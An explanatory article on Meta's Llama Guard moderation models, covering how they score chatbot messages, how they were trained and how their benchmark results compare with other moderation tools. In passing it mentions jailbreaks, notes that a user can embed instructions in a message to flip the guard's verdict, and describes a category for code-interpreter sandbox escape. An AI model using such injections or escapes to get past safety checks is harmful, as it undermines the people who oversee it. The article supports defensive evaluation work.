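# Llama Guard: Meta's open safety classifier and how it compares with other moderation tools

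## How Llama Guard reaches a verdict

Llama Guard is a family of language models from Meta built solely to label messages between a person and a chatbot as safe or unsafe. Researchers call such a model a guard model. Meta published the first version in December 2023 and reported that it matched or beat the commercial moderation tools of the time. Independent testers and rival developers have since argued that it misses too much harmful content. Much of the disagreement stems from differences in how testers set up the classifier and which statistic they report.

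Developers cannot rely on a chatbot alone to refuse dangerous requests, because users keep finding wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get past its training. A separate check can still stop a harmful reply after a jailbreak has worked. The check can run on the user's message (prompt classification) and again on the chatbot's reply (response classification).

In 2023 the obvious candidates for such a check were tools for moderating online posts, such as Google's Perspective API, OpenAI's Moderation API and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) criticizes these tools on four points. None distinguished between the user and the chatbot, although users mostly ask for information and chatbots mostly supply it. Each enforced one fixed policy, meaning a list of harm categories with descriptions of what counts as unsafe in each. Developers could use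 the tools only through an API, a paid or rate-limited connection to the provider's servers, and so could not retrain them. The underlying models were also small.

The descriptions that OpenAI and Google published support the complaints about fixed policies and size. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) built OpenAI's classifier from a "lightweight" language model with eight separate output units, one for each category. Adding a ninth category would have required a new unit and new labelled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that this type of classifier never receives the policy text and has to infer the rules from the examples. For Perspective, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, chose a standard model of about 102 million parameters to keep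 response times short. Llama Guard has nearly 7 billion parameters, which makes it slower to run. According to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), current guard models need a graphics processor to run at a usable speed and take seconds per message on an ordinary processor.

The complaints describe the moderation tools of 2023 better than today's. OpenAI's moderation service now returns separate results for a chatbot's input and output, though it still applies a fixed list of categories and is available only through an API. Since October 2025, OpenAI has also offered downloadable models that take the developer's own policy as input. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, will close it on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

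### The input

Llama Guard is an ordinary text-generating model, and everything it needs for a verdict arrives in one block of text with four parts.

Llama Guard receives its policy as a numbered list of categories, each with a plain-language description. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the original wording, which sorts conduct under the headings "Should not" and "Can". Under criminal planning, for instance, a message should not help people plan a theft, but it can explain how crimes happen as long as it doesn't give enough detail to serve as a guide to committing them. An instruction at the top of the prompt specifies whether the model should judge the user or the "agent", meaning the chatbot. The conversation comes after the policy, and the prompt ends with the required output format.

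The same model does both tasks, and only the wording of the instruction changes. Inan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot that suggests stealing one from the zoo. When the model is instructed to assess the user's message, the correct output is "safe", since asking about buying a tiger breaks no rule in the policy. When it is instructed to assess the chatbot's reply, the correct output is "unsafe", followed by O3, the code for criminal planning.

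Meta's documentation says the developer must leave the chatbot's reply out of the conversation when the model judges the user; otherwise the advice to steal could count against the person who asked. But a reply often makes sense only as an answer to something, and Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page for Llama Guard 4, which keeps the same four-part input, requires the user's message to be present when the model judges the reply.

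Because the policy is just text, a developer can replace it without retraining the model. In zero-shot adaptation, the developer pastes in new category names, with or without descriptions. Few-shot adaptation adds two to four examples for each category, some unsafe and some safe, with the safe ones chosen to resemble violations. Inan and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this design. The user's message is in the same text as the instructions, so a user can try to insert instructions that change the verdict.

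### The output and the score

The first line of the output is "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the violated categories. Each word is a single token, the unit in which a language model produces text, so the probability the model assigns to "unsafe" can be used as a score.

Before a language model emits a token, it computes a raw figure for every token in its vocabulary. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, take the raw figures for the two verdict words, *s* for "safe" and *u* for "unsafe", and turn them into a probability:

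score = exp(*u*) / (exp(*s*) + exp(*u*))

If *s* exceeds *u* by 0.85, the score is about 0.3. The developer treats a message as unsafe if its score is above a set threshold, so this message would pass at a threshold of 0.5 but count as unsafe at 0.2. Meta's model card leaves the choice of threshold to the developer. A homework helper for children might justify 0.2, while a writing tool for crime novelists might justify a threshold well above 0.5.

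A developer who looks only at the generated word can't choose a threshold. If the software always picks the more likely of the two words, the result is the same as a threshold of 0.5, and a message at 0.49 looks no different from one at 0.01. If the software picks words at random in proportion to their probabilities, a message with a score of 0.3 comes out "unsafe" about three times in ten. LuisVasquezBSC warns against this in *Tutorial*, a guide on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and adds that Llama Guard 3 starts its output with blank space, so the first token isn't the verdict. Developers can get around this by adding the blank space to the input and reading the probabilities for the token after it. The wrapper documented on Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* page returns the verdict and the category codes but leaves the score field empty.

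Llama Guard also assigns a probability to the category code, and it can be much lower than the probability of "unsafe". In *How to get the probability score from Llama-Guard*, a Hugging Face thread started by the user ctdfuji, one participant ran a later version of the model on a chatbot reply urging someone who felt low to go to a bar and get drunk. The word "unsafe" had a probability of 0.97, while the digit identifying the category had a probability of 0.73.

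If the policy lists only one category, the model checks only for that category. With only sexual content on the list, the advice to steal a tiger should come out "safe", because no rule in the input forbids theft. Inan and colleagues used this to get a separate score for each category, which required running the model once per category.

### The categories and the training

The first version came with six categories, which Meta wrote as a sample and said did not necessarily reflect its internal rules. Later versions use a list from the industry consortium MLCommons. The counts below cover the whole annotated dataset.

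| Category | Unsafe under the policy | Allowed | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O1 Violence and hate | Help with violence, slurs, calls for discrimination | Information and history | 1,750 | 1,909 |
| O2 Sexual content | Erotic conversation | Sex education, sexual health | 283 | 347 |
| O3 Criminal planning | Help with theft, kidnapping, financial crime | General accounts of how crimes happen | 3,915 | 4,292 |
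| O4 Guns and illegal weapons | Help with weapons crimes | Debate about gun ownership | 166 | 222 |
| O5 Controlled substances | Help with trafficking or using drugs, alcohol or tobacco | Chemistry and effects | 566 | 581 |
| O6 Self-harm | Encouragement, information on methods | Statistics, health resources | 89 | 96 |
| Safe | | | 7,228 | 6,550 |

Criminal planning covers offences that fit no other category, yet it accounts for 58% of the unsafe prompts. Self-harm has the most unusual rule. If a person hints at wanting to hurt themselves, even an entirely supportive reply is unsafe if it doesn't point to health resources. The model therefore has to detect an omission, and self-harm is also the category with the least training data, with fewer than a hundred prompts and fewer than a hundred responses.

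The prompts came from Anthropic, a rival AI company. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues paid 324 American crowdworkers to provoke a chatbot into harmful statements, then released the 38,961 conversations. About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of them, so the conversations are less varied than one might expect from the total. Meta's researchers kept only the opening message of a conversation and had an internal Llama model write new replies, some compliant and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team, specialists in attacking AI systems, then labelled each message and each reply as safe or unsafe and assigned a category. This produced 13,997 prompt-response pairs, all in English. The researchers randomly assigned about 10,500 pairs to training and 3,500 to testing.

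Meta built Llama Guard by fine-tuning Llama 2-7B, the smallest of the three Llama 2 models, which it chose to keep running costs down. Training adjusted the model's parameters to make the correct output more probable for each four-part input. It took 500 steps, about one pass through the data, on one machine with eight graphics processors. When Inan and colleagues gave Llama 2-7B a comparable task without this fine-tuning, it produced only malformed outputs.

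A model trained on the same six categories in the same order 10,000 times can learn that theft is always "unsafe, O3" and ignore the policy in its input. To prevent this, the researchers varied the lists. In some examples they removed categories that the message did not violate and left the answer unchanged. In others they removed every category that the message did violate and changed the answer to "safe". They also shuffled the numbering, so that criminal planning might be O3 in one example and O5 in the next. A model that had memorised the original list would get many of these examples wrong.

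*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) still uses the technique of reordering and renumbering the rules in training data, but it draws on policies of up to 100 rules and includes altered versions in which a changed rule changes the right answer. Llama Guard was trained on only six categories, so it learned to apply parts of one familiar policy but had no practice with unfamiliar ones. That may be why *DynaGuard* (2025) describes Llama Guard's zero-shot adaptation as limited outside subjects close to toxicity.

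### Measuring the verdicts

Suppose a guard model checks 1,000 messages, of which 100 are in fact unsafe. The counts are invented.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe messages | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe messages | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of unsafe messages that the model flags, here 80 out of 100, or 0.80. The miss rate is the remainder, 0.20. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are unsafe, here 80 out of 125, or 0.64. The false alarm rate, which many papers call the false positive rate, is the share of safe messages that the model flags, here 45 out of 900, or 0.05. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80), or 0.71. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so a model cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything.

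Precision depends heavily on how common unsafe messages are. In Meta's dataset, 48% of the prompts are unsafe, whereas Markov and colleagues found something undesirable in only 3.4% of a random sample of OpenAI's traffic. A model with the recall and false alarm rate in the table would have a precision of 0.94 if 48% of messages were unsafe, but only 0.36 if 3.4% were, which means nearly two in three flags would be mistaken.

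All these numbers are measured at a single threshold. Lowering it flags more messages, which raises recall and usually lowers precision. Plotting precision against recall for every possible threshold gives a curve, and the area under it, AUPRC, summarizes the classifier's performance in one number. A perfect classifier has an AUPRC of 1, and one that scores messages at random has an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of test messages that are unsafe. Inan and colleagues made AUPRC their main measure, but it depends only on how the scores rank the messages. Halving every score would leave AUPRC unchanged, yet every message would then pass at a threshold of 0.5. A classifier with a high AUPRC can therefore still miss a large share of unsafe messages at the threshold a developer uses.

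A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that verdicts given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Confidence is the probability of whichever verdict the model gives, so an "unsafe" score of 0.3 is a "safe" verdict with a confidence of 0.7. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), testers sort the verdicts into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. If a bin holds 100 verdicts given with 95% confidence and 80 of them are correct, its gap is 15 percentage points.

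Liu and colleagues consider an expected calibration error (ECE) above 10% poor. The first Llama Guard averaged 28.5% on prompts and 22.7% on responses across their public test sets. On the set for which they plotted its confidence, it gave most verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence. A Llama Guard score of 0.3 therefore does not reliably mean that three in ten such messages are unsafe, and a developer who wants a particular miss rate has to find the threshold by testing on their own labelled messages.

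## The 2023 evidence that it matched commercial tools

To support the claim that Llama Guard matched or beat commercial tools, Inan and colleagues compared its area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), where higher is better, with that of OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API.

| Test set | Llama Guard | OpenAI API | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
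| Meta's own responses | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard scored lower only on the dataset that OpenAI had labelled for its own classifier, and the gap was 0.009. The researchers gave it no examples from either public dataset and only replaced the policy in its input with each dataset's categories and a brief description. Meta trained it on only about 10,500 examples, whereas Markov and colleagues at OpenAI experimented with a training set of roughly 219,000, including 60,000 from the company's real traffic.

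### The two public datasets

OpenAI's moderation set contains 1,680 pieces of text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and from language models. OpenAI labelled them under its own policy, which covers sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. *RigorLLM* (2024) later tested on 1,551 of the examples and counted 522 of those as harmful.

*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is closer to the job Meta built Llama Guard for. It samples what people typed into a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna over two weeks in spring 2023. The dataset has 10,166 opening messages, about 7% of them toxic, split at random into a training half and a test half. The toxic messages often make harmful requests in harmless wording. One example in the paper politely asks for a ranking of races by IQ.

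Four researchers labelled 5,634 of the messages by hand. The rest count as non-toxic because Perspective scored them below about 0.04. In a trial, this shortcut missed one toxic message in 48. At their recommended settings, OpenAI's API flagged only 11.7% of the toxic messages and Perspective only 2.7%.

Both datasets remain in use. OpenAI ran its own downloadable guard models on them in *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*.

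### Comparing tools with different categories

OpenAI's API and Perspective return a separate score for each of their categories, and those categories differ from each other and from Meta's. To get one score per message, Inan and colleagues took the highest:

score(*i*) = max over categories *c* of score(*c*, *i*)

If an API gives a message 0.10 for hate, 0.62 for violence and 0.03 for sexual content, its overall score is the highest of the three, 0.62, even if the annotators chose a different category. Llama Guard doesn't need this step because its probability for "unsafe" already covers every category in its input. Using the highest score is reasonable, but it assumes that 0.4 for harassment is as serious a warning as 0.4 for violence, which may not be true of a given API.

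The single-category results use different scoring rules for Llama Guard and the APIs, and the difference favours the APIs. Llama Guard was scored under a one-vs-all rule. For weapons, for example, it received a policy with weapons as the only category, so flagging a request for help with a theft counted as a false alarm.

A developer can't restrict an API to a category it doesn't have. The researchers therefore tested the APIs on only the weapons messages and the safe ones, a rule they call one-vs-benign. This left out unsafe messages from other categories, so an API wouldn't be penalized for flagging the theft. Inan and colleagues acknowledge that the rule removes some of the hardest cases and can produce optimistic results.

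### Meta's own test set

The gaps are widest on Meta's own data. The table gives AUPRC on prompts. The number of test prompts in each category is an estimate, equal to a quarter of that category in the full dataset.

| Category | Test prompts | Llama Guard | OpenAI API | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and hate | 440 | 0.857 | 0.666 | 0.578 |
| Sexual content | 70 | 0.692 | 0.231 | 0.243 |
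| Criminal planning | 980 | 0.927 | 0.596 | 0.534 |
| Guns and illegal weapons | 40 | 0.798 | 0.035 | 0.054 |
| Controlled substances | 140 | 0.944 | 0.085 | 0.110 |
| Self-harm | 22 | 0.842 | 0.417 | 0.107 |

On weapons and drugs, the APIs barely beat random scoring, which would get about 0.02 and 0.07. Neither API had a category for these subjects, and OpenAI's had none for theft or fraud either. About 69% of the unsafe prompts in Meta's dataset fall under criminal planning, weapons or drugs. An API that caught every violent, hateful, sexual and self-harm prompt but nothing else would have had a recall of 0.31. The results therefore depended largely on whose categories Meta used. OpenAI has since added "illicit" categories for advice on committing crimes, according to its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026).

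Missing categories don't fully explain Llama Guard's lead, because it also led on violence, sexual content and self-harm, which OpenAI's API did cover. But the labels for these categories also follow Meta's policy, and the same red team labelled both the training and test examples. On sexual content, OpenAI's API had an AUPRC of 0.231 on Meta's test set, while Markov and colleagues had reported 0.970 for their classifier in 2022 on public data labelled under OpenAI's policy. Part of the gap arises because sexual content is rare in Meta's set, and AUPRC falls when unsafe messages are rare. The rest is probably due to differences in what the two policies allow.

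The self-harm figures are based on about two dozen prompts, so one prompt changes recall by about four percentage points. Llama Guard's lead there is too large for one or two prompts to explain, but its exact size is unreliable.

Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety and OpenAI's GPT-4 gave no probabilities, so the researchers could not compute an AUPRC for them. In an appendix, they compared all five tools at one fixed setting each, with a threshold of 0.5 for those that gave a probability.

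| Tool | Precision, prompts | Recall, prompts | F1, prompts | F1, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.880 | 0.864 | 0.872 | 0.884 |
| GPT-4 | 0.717 | 0.947 | 0.816 | 0.801 |
| Azure | 0.788 | 0.515 | 0.623 | 0.644 |
| OpenAI API | 0.874 | 0.250 | 0.389 | 0.478 |
| Perspective API | 0.817 | 0.219 | 0.346 | 0.373 |

GPT-4 is the most informative comparison here because it was the only other tool that could take a policy in its prompt, as Llama Guard does. It missed about 5% of the unsafe prompts, against 14% for Llama Guard. But the precision and recall figures imply that it also flagged about 35% of the safe prompts, against about 11% for Llama Guard. Llama Guard has the better F1, but a developer who worries mainly about misses would have preferred GPT-4. Unlike GPT-4, Llama Guard had also been trained on thousands of labels from the same annotators.

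Azure had a small advantage because the researchers tried every cut-off on its severity scale of 0 to 6 and kept the one that worked best on the dataset.

The F1 of 0.389 for OpenAI's API is the weakest evidence in the table because it depends on the threshold of 0.5. Results on the ToxicChat dataset show how much the threshold matters. Lin and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.206 using the API's own verdicts. In January 2024 the same team tested an updated API on a new version of the dataset with a threshold of 0.02 and got an F1 of 0.614, according to LMSYS's *ToxicChat-T5-Large Model Card*. The update may account for some of the improvement, but a threshold of 0.5 clearly suited the API badly.

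### OpenAI's set and changing the policy

OpenAI's dataset favours OpenAI's classifier instead of Llama Guard. Markov and colleagues, who built that classifier, found it unsurprising that it did best on data labelled with its own categories. Inan and colleagues used the dataset to measure how well Llama Guard could adapt to someone else's policy without retraining.

| Method | AUPRC on OpenAI's set |
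|---|---|
| Llama Guard with Meta's categories | 0.837 |
| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories (zero-shot) | 0.847 |
| OpenAI API | 0.856 |
| Llama Guard with descriptions and 2 to 4 examples per category (few-shot) | 0.872 |

The paper's most striking result is that Llama Guard, given a handful of examples in its input, beat OpenAI's API on OpenAI's own data. But the differences between the two tools are small, and the researchers gave no error bars. Treating AUPRC as a simple proportion over the roughly 522 harmful examples gives a rough standard error of about 0.016 for a score near 0.85. That equals Llama Guard's lead over the API with examples and exceeds its deficit without them. The error on a difference should be somewhat smaller, since both tools judged the same texts, but either gap could still be due to chance.

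A repeat of the test supports this. In *AEGIS*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues at Nvidia (2024) ran Llama Guard on OpenAI's test set with Meta's original categories and got 0.845, compared with Meta's 0.837. The difference between these two runs of nominally the same test is nearly as large as Meta's gain from switching to OpenAI's categories.

It is also unclear how closely Llama Guard followed the new policy. In the AUPRC figures above, a verdict counts as correct if the message is unsafe for any reason. When Inan and colleagues scored each of OpenAI's categories separately, Llama Guard performed worse, because Meta's categories do not separate hate from calls for violence and give no specific guidance on harassment or sexual content involving minors. Adding examples to the input narrowed the gaps.

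*Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a less favourable result. The researchers gave Llama Guard 210 chatbot replies that Perspective had rated extremely toxic, with at least one score above 0.9. Llama Guard flagged 49 with its default policy and 68, about a third, with a policy rewritten to follow Perspective's definitions. Because Perspective had selected the replies, some could have been its own false alarms, but the researchers read through them and found Llama Guard's verdicts questionable.

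The policy later became harder to change because the standard template for Llama Guard 3 has 14 fixed categories and no field for a developer's own rules. *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026) therefore bypassed the template and assembled the input text by hand.

### ToxicChat and fine-tuning

ToxicChat is the most neutral of the three test sets because none of the tools from Meta, OpenAI or Google had been trained on it. Llama Guard led OpenAI's API by 0.038. With about 365 toxic messages in the test half, the same rough estimate gives a standard error of around 0.025 for each score, so this lead is not conclusive on its own either. Ghosh and colleagues measured 0.664 for Llama Guard with Meta's original categories, better than the 0.626 Meta got after adapting the policy to ToxicChat, so there is no sign that the new policy text helped on this dataset.

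Fine-tuning helped much more. Inan and colleagues trained both Llama Guard and plain Llama 2-7B, the model they had built it from, on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of ToxicChat's training half. With 20% of the data, or about 1,000 messages, Llama Guard matched a Llama 2-7B trained on all of it, and it did better when both had the same amount. Its earlier training on Meta's policy evidently helped it learn a different one, so a developer with few labelled messages would have much less annotation to do by starting from Llama Guard.

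The comparison leaves out the alternative of training a small model. LMSYS, the group that hosts ToxicChat, fine-tuned T5-large, an older language model about a tenth of Llama Guard's size, and reached an AUPRC of 0.885. *R²-Guard* (2024) reports that this model took 0.06 seconds per message, while Llama Guard took 1.34. The T5 model was still competitive two years later. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.822 for it, against 0.837 for a new guard model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama and trained on ToxicChat. Llama Guard was therefore not the obvious starting point for a developer with thousands of labelled messages and one settled policy.

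Nvidia's results independently support fine-tuning on a broader policy. Ghosh and colleagues trained Llama Guard on about 11,000 examples labelled under Nvidia's categories. On Nvidia's test set, AUPRC rose only from 0.930 to 0.941, but F1 rose from 0.62 to 0.85 in the version that treated borderline messages as unsafe. The original model already ranked the messages well, so training helped mainly by moving the cutoff between safe and unsafe to fit Nvidia's policy.

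### Reruns by other researchers

Two research groups with their own guard models tested both Llama Guard and OpenAI's API on the public datasets, and their results can be used to check Meta's AUPRC figures.

| Source | OpenAI's set: Llama Guard | OpenAI's set: OpenAI API | ToxicChat: Llama Guard | ToxicChat: OpenAI API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inan and colleagues | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.626 | 0.588 |
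| *RigorLLM* | 0.816 | 0.836 | 0.798 | 0.716 |
| *R²-Guard* | 0.788 | 0.870 | 0.698 | 0.617 |

The scores vary a lot, partly because the test set-ups differed. *RigorLLM* used only the first 1,000 test messages from ToxicChat, of which 22% were toxic, and that alone raises AUPRC. *R²-Guard* kept Llama Guard's default prompt and reported 0.788 on OpenAI's set. Nvidia also used the default categories on that set but got 0.845, so implementation details must matter too.

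In all of these tests, OpenAI's API scored higher than Llama Guard on OpenAI's dataset and lower on ToxicChat. Both reruns found that Llama Guard led on ToxicChat by about 0.08, twice the lead Meta reported. *WildGuard* (2024) found the same order using F1 scores. The API scored 0.790 and Llama Guard 0.758 on OpenAI's dataset, while on ToxicChat the API scored 0.254 and Llama Guard 0.616. In the same study, GPT-4 scored below Llama Guard on OpenAI's dataset, at 0.705, and above it on ToxicChat, at 0.683.

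Meta's claim is therefore best supported on real messages to a chatbot, where Llama Guard was better at ranking toxic messages than OpenAI's API of the time. That lead may have been brief. LMSYS measured 0.631 for the API as updated in January 2024, slightly above Meta's original figure for Llama Guard, but used the newer version of ToxicChat. On OpenAI's own dataset, "matched" is a fair description of the results in Meta's run and *RigorLLM*, but it overstates Llama Guard's result in *R²-Guard*, where the API led by 0.082. Only a single run by Meta supports the claim that Llama Guard could overtake the API there with a few examples. Llama Guard's large margins on Meta's own data show that it had learned Meta's policy well, which was useful to developers who wanted that policy and could not get it from an API.

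## Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and Meta's open release of them

Much of the first Llama Guard's lead over commercial tools came from tests labelled under Meta's own six categories. From Llama Guard 2 on, Meta used a list of categories from the industry consortium MLCommons that other companies could also adopt. Later versions added support for more languages and for images, as well as checks on the tools a chatbot uses.

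| Version | Released | Built from | Categories | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | April 2024 | Llama 3 8B | 11 | Text |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | July 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | Text in eight languages, tool calls |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 2024 | Llama 3.2 1B | 13 | Text |
| Llama Guard 3-11B Vision | 2024 | Llama 3.2 Vision | 13 | Text with an image |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 14 | Text, tool calls, several images |

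### Llama Guard 2 and the MLCommons categories

According to the model card, which Hugging Face's *Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B-GGUF* page reproduces, Meta made the switch because guard models with different policies are hard to compare, and a shared list would ease that problem. Meta describes itself on its *Llama Protections* page as an active participant in MLCommons' AI safety working group, so it was not adopting an outsider's standard.

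Llama Guard 2 covers 11 of the 13 hazards that MLCommons lists. Meta left out defamation and elections because judging them requires current facts and a way to verify statements. The table shows the codes the model outputs and the share of unsafe replies that version 2 missed in Meta's tests.

| Category | Code in version 2 | Code in versions 3-8B and 4 | Miss rate, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | S1 | S1 | 4.2% |
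| Non-violent crimes | S2 | S2 | 8.2% |
| Sex crimes | S3 | S3 | 27.5% |
| Child exploitation | S4 | S4 | 26.7% |
| Defamation | | S5 | |
| Specialized advice | S5 | S6 | 19.2% |
| Privacy | S6 | S7 | 5.7% |
| Intellectual property | S7 | S8 | 9.9% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | S8 | S9 | 26.3% |
| Hate | S9 | S10 | 19.0% |
| Self-harm | S10 | S11 | 27.7% |
| Sexual content | S11 | S12 | 22.9% |
| Elections | | S13 | |
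| Code interpreter abuse | | S14 | |

The category codes shifted between versions, so software written for version 2 would read a defamation verdict from version 3 as specialized advice. The category descriptions also changed. The first version's policy listed what a chatbot should not do and what it can do, while the descriptions in Meta's *Llama Guard 2* documentation contain only prohibitions. Any specialized financial, medical or legal advice is unsafe under the "specialized advice" category, so the developer of a health chatbot would have to rewrite or remove that category.

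To build the model, Meta relabelled the first version's training data under the new categories. It also made harder examples by taking a labelled message and having Llama 2 70B write a different policy that reversed the correct answer. Like the shuffled category lists in the first version's training, these pairs trained the model to base its answer on the policy it was given.

On Meta's internal test set, at a threshold of 0.5, Llama Guard 2 had an F1 of 0.915. GPT-4 reached 0.796, Azure 0.519, OpenAI's API 0.347 and Perspective 0.265. Llama Guard 2 flagged 4.0% of the safe messages and GPT-4 flagged 15.1%.

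Llama Guard 2 missed more than a quarter of the unsafe replies in four categories, including child exploitation and self-harm, even though Meta counted replies flagged under the wrong category as caught. Self-harm had the highest miss rate and was also the smallest category in the first version's training data.

Meta also tested on three public datasets whose safety policies differ from its own. XSTest checks whether a model mistakes harmless questions for dangerous ones, and BeaverTails counts more content as "unsafe" than Meta does. MD-Judge is a rival guard model that was trained partly on BeaverTails. Each cell in the table gives F1, followed by the false alarm rate.

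| Test set | Llama Guard 2 | GPT-4 | MD-Judge | OpenAI API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.884 / 8.4% | 0.895 / 12.8% | 0.856 / 17.2% | 0.576 / 4.0% |
| OpenAI's set | 0.807 / 6.0% | 0.842 / 9.2% | 0.768 / 21.2% | 0.788 / 15.6% |
| BeaverTails | 0.736 / 5.9% | 0.802 / 25.6% | 0.849 / 9.8% | 0.284 / 5.6% |

GPT-4 had the better F1 on all three, so Meta's claim that Llama Guard 2 offers a superior trade-off depends on how much a developer minds false alarms. The BeaverTails result supports Meta's point about policies. After Meta fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on that dataset, the model's F1 rose to 0.852 and its false alarm rate to 10.1%, almost exactly MD-Judge's figures.

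### Llama Guard 3

Version 3-8B handles English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. It also classifies a chatbot's use of web search and of a code interpreter, a program that runs code the chatbot writes. A new category, S14, covers attempts to abuse the interpreter, for example by breaking out of the isolated environment where the code runs.

Meta extended the training data to cover search and code abuse, according to its card on Microsoft's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* page. For search, Llama 3 wrote replies based on Brave search results. For code abuse, one language model wrote safe and unsafe requests, and a second, which had no safety training, carried them out. To reduce false alarms, Meta chose safe examples that were close to being unsafe and added harmless multilingual prompts that chatbots tend to refuse.

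Version 3 also added defamation and elections, the two categories Meta had left out a few months earlier. Meta still warns that judging content in these categories, and in intellectual property, may require current facts, and it recommends more complex systems for uses where these categories matter most.

On English responses, Llama Guard 3 scored an F1 of 0.939, up from 0.877 for Llama Guard 2, and its false alarm rate fell from 8.1% to 4.0%. The results for other languages combine prompts and responses.

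| Language | Llama Guard 2: F1 / false alarms | Llama Guard 3-8B: F1 / false alarms | GPT-4: F1 / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.911 / 1.2% | 0.943 / 3.6% | 0.795 / 15.7% |
| German | 0.795 / 6.2% | 0.877 / 3.2% | 0.691 / 12.3% |
| Hindi | 0.832 / 6.2% | 0.871 / 5.0% | 0.709 / 20.6% |
| Italian | 0.681 / 3.9% | 0.873 / 3.8% | 0.753 / 20.4% |
| Portuguese | 0.845 / 3.2% | 0.860 / 6.0% | 0.738 / 20.7% |
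| Spanish | 0.876 / 0.1% | 0.875 / 2.3% | 0.711 / 16.9% |
| Thai | 0.822 / 7.8% | 0.834 / 3.0% | 0.688 / 16.8% |

The F1 score rose by 0.19 in Italian but did not improve in Spanish, where false alarms increased. A separate table in the card shows that version 3 missed 6.9% of unsafe replies in English and 19.5% in the other languages, a gap that these F1 scores do not reveal.

Performance on tool use improved more. For code interpreter abuse, F1 rose from 0.683 to 0.885 and the false alarm rate fell from 67% to 12.5%. GPT-4 flagged 90% of the safe examples in that test, which would make it useless at that setting.

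Meta also released smaller and broader variants. Llama Guard 3-1B is a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, according to Microsoft's *Llama-Guard-3-1B* page, and omits the code interpreter category. Meta shrank it further for phones and similar devices through pruning, which removes parts of the network, and quantization, which stores each remaining parameter in fewer bits, in this case four. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024) describes the result as a significant improvement on its predecessors in safety and efficiency. Meta also quantized the 8B model, to eight bits, which cut the file size by about 40%. F1 on English replies fell only from 0.939 to 0.936, but recall on replies in other languages fell from 0.805 to 0.785.

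The vision model judges a prompt made up of text and an image, or the chatbot's text reply to one. In *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024) report building it from Llama 3.2 Vision and testing it on internal data labelled with the MLCommons categories. According to Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision* page, Meta reports a higher F1 score than GPT-4o on replies. The model did worse on prompts, with more misses and more false alarms, which Meta attributes to the ambiguity of prompts. Whether "how do I buy this" is harmful depends on the picture, and even then the user's intention may be unclear, whereas a reply usually shows how the chatbot understood the question.

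### Llama Guard 4

Meta (2025) announced Llama Guard 4 on April 29, 2025, as a single safeguard for text and images. Meta built it from Llama 4 Scout, a much larger "mixture of experts" model. In an ordinary language model, every token passes through the same feedforward block in each layer. Each mixture-of-experts layer in Scout instead has one shared expert, which processes every token, and sixteen routed experts. A small component called a router chooses among the routed experts for each token.

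Meta removed all sixteen routed experts and the routers and kept the shared expert. Each of these layers became an ordinary feedforward block initialized with the shared expert's weights. This shrank the model to 12 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single GPU. Meta did no further pre-training. The shared expert had been trained to work alongside the routed ones, so the safety training presumably had to recover some lost performance as well as teach the new task.

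For that training, Meta combined the data for Llama Guard 3-8B and the vision model. It added examples with several images, usually two to five, and more multilingual text, some written by experts and some translated from English. The training data had about three text-only examples for every one with images.

The card, which NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B* page reproduces, gives results on chatbot replies from an in-house test set. Meta listed the change from version 3 beside each score, and the version 3 figures below are the scores minus those changes.

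| Test | Recall: version 4 | Recall: version 3 | False alarms: version 4 | False alarms: version 3 | F1: version 4 | F1: version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 69% | 65% | 11% | 14% | 61% | 53% |
| Multilingual | 43% | 45% | 3% | 4% | 51% | 51% |
| Single image | 41% | 31% | 9% | 9% | 38% | 30% |
| Multiple images | 61% | 41% | 9% | 10% | 52% | 35% |

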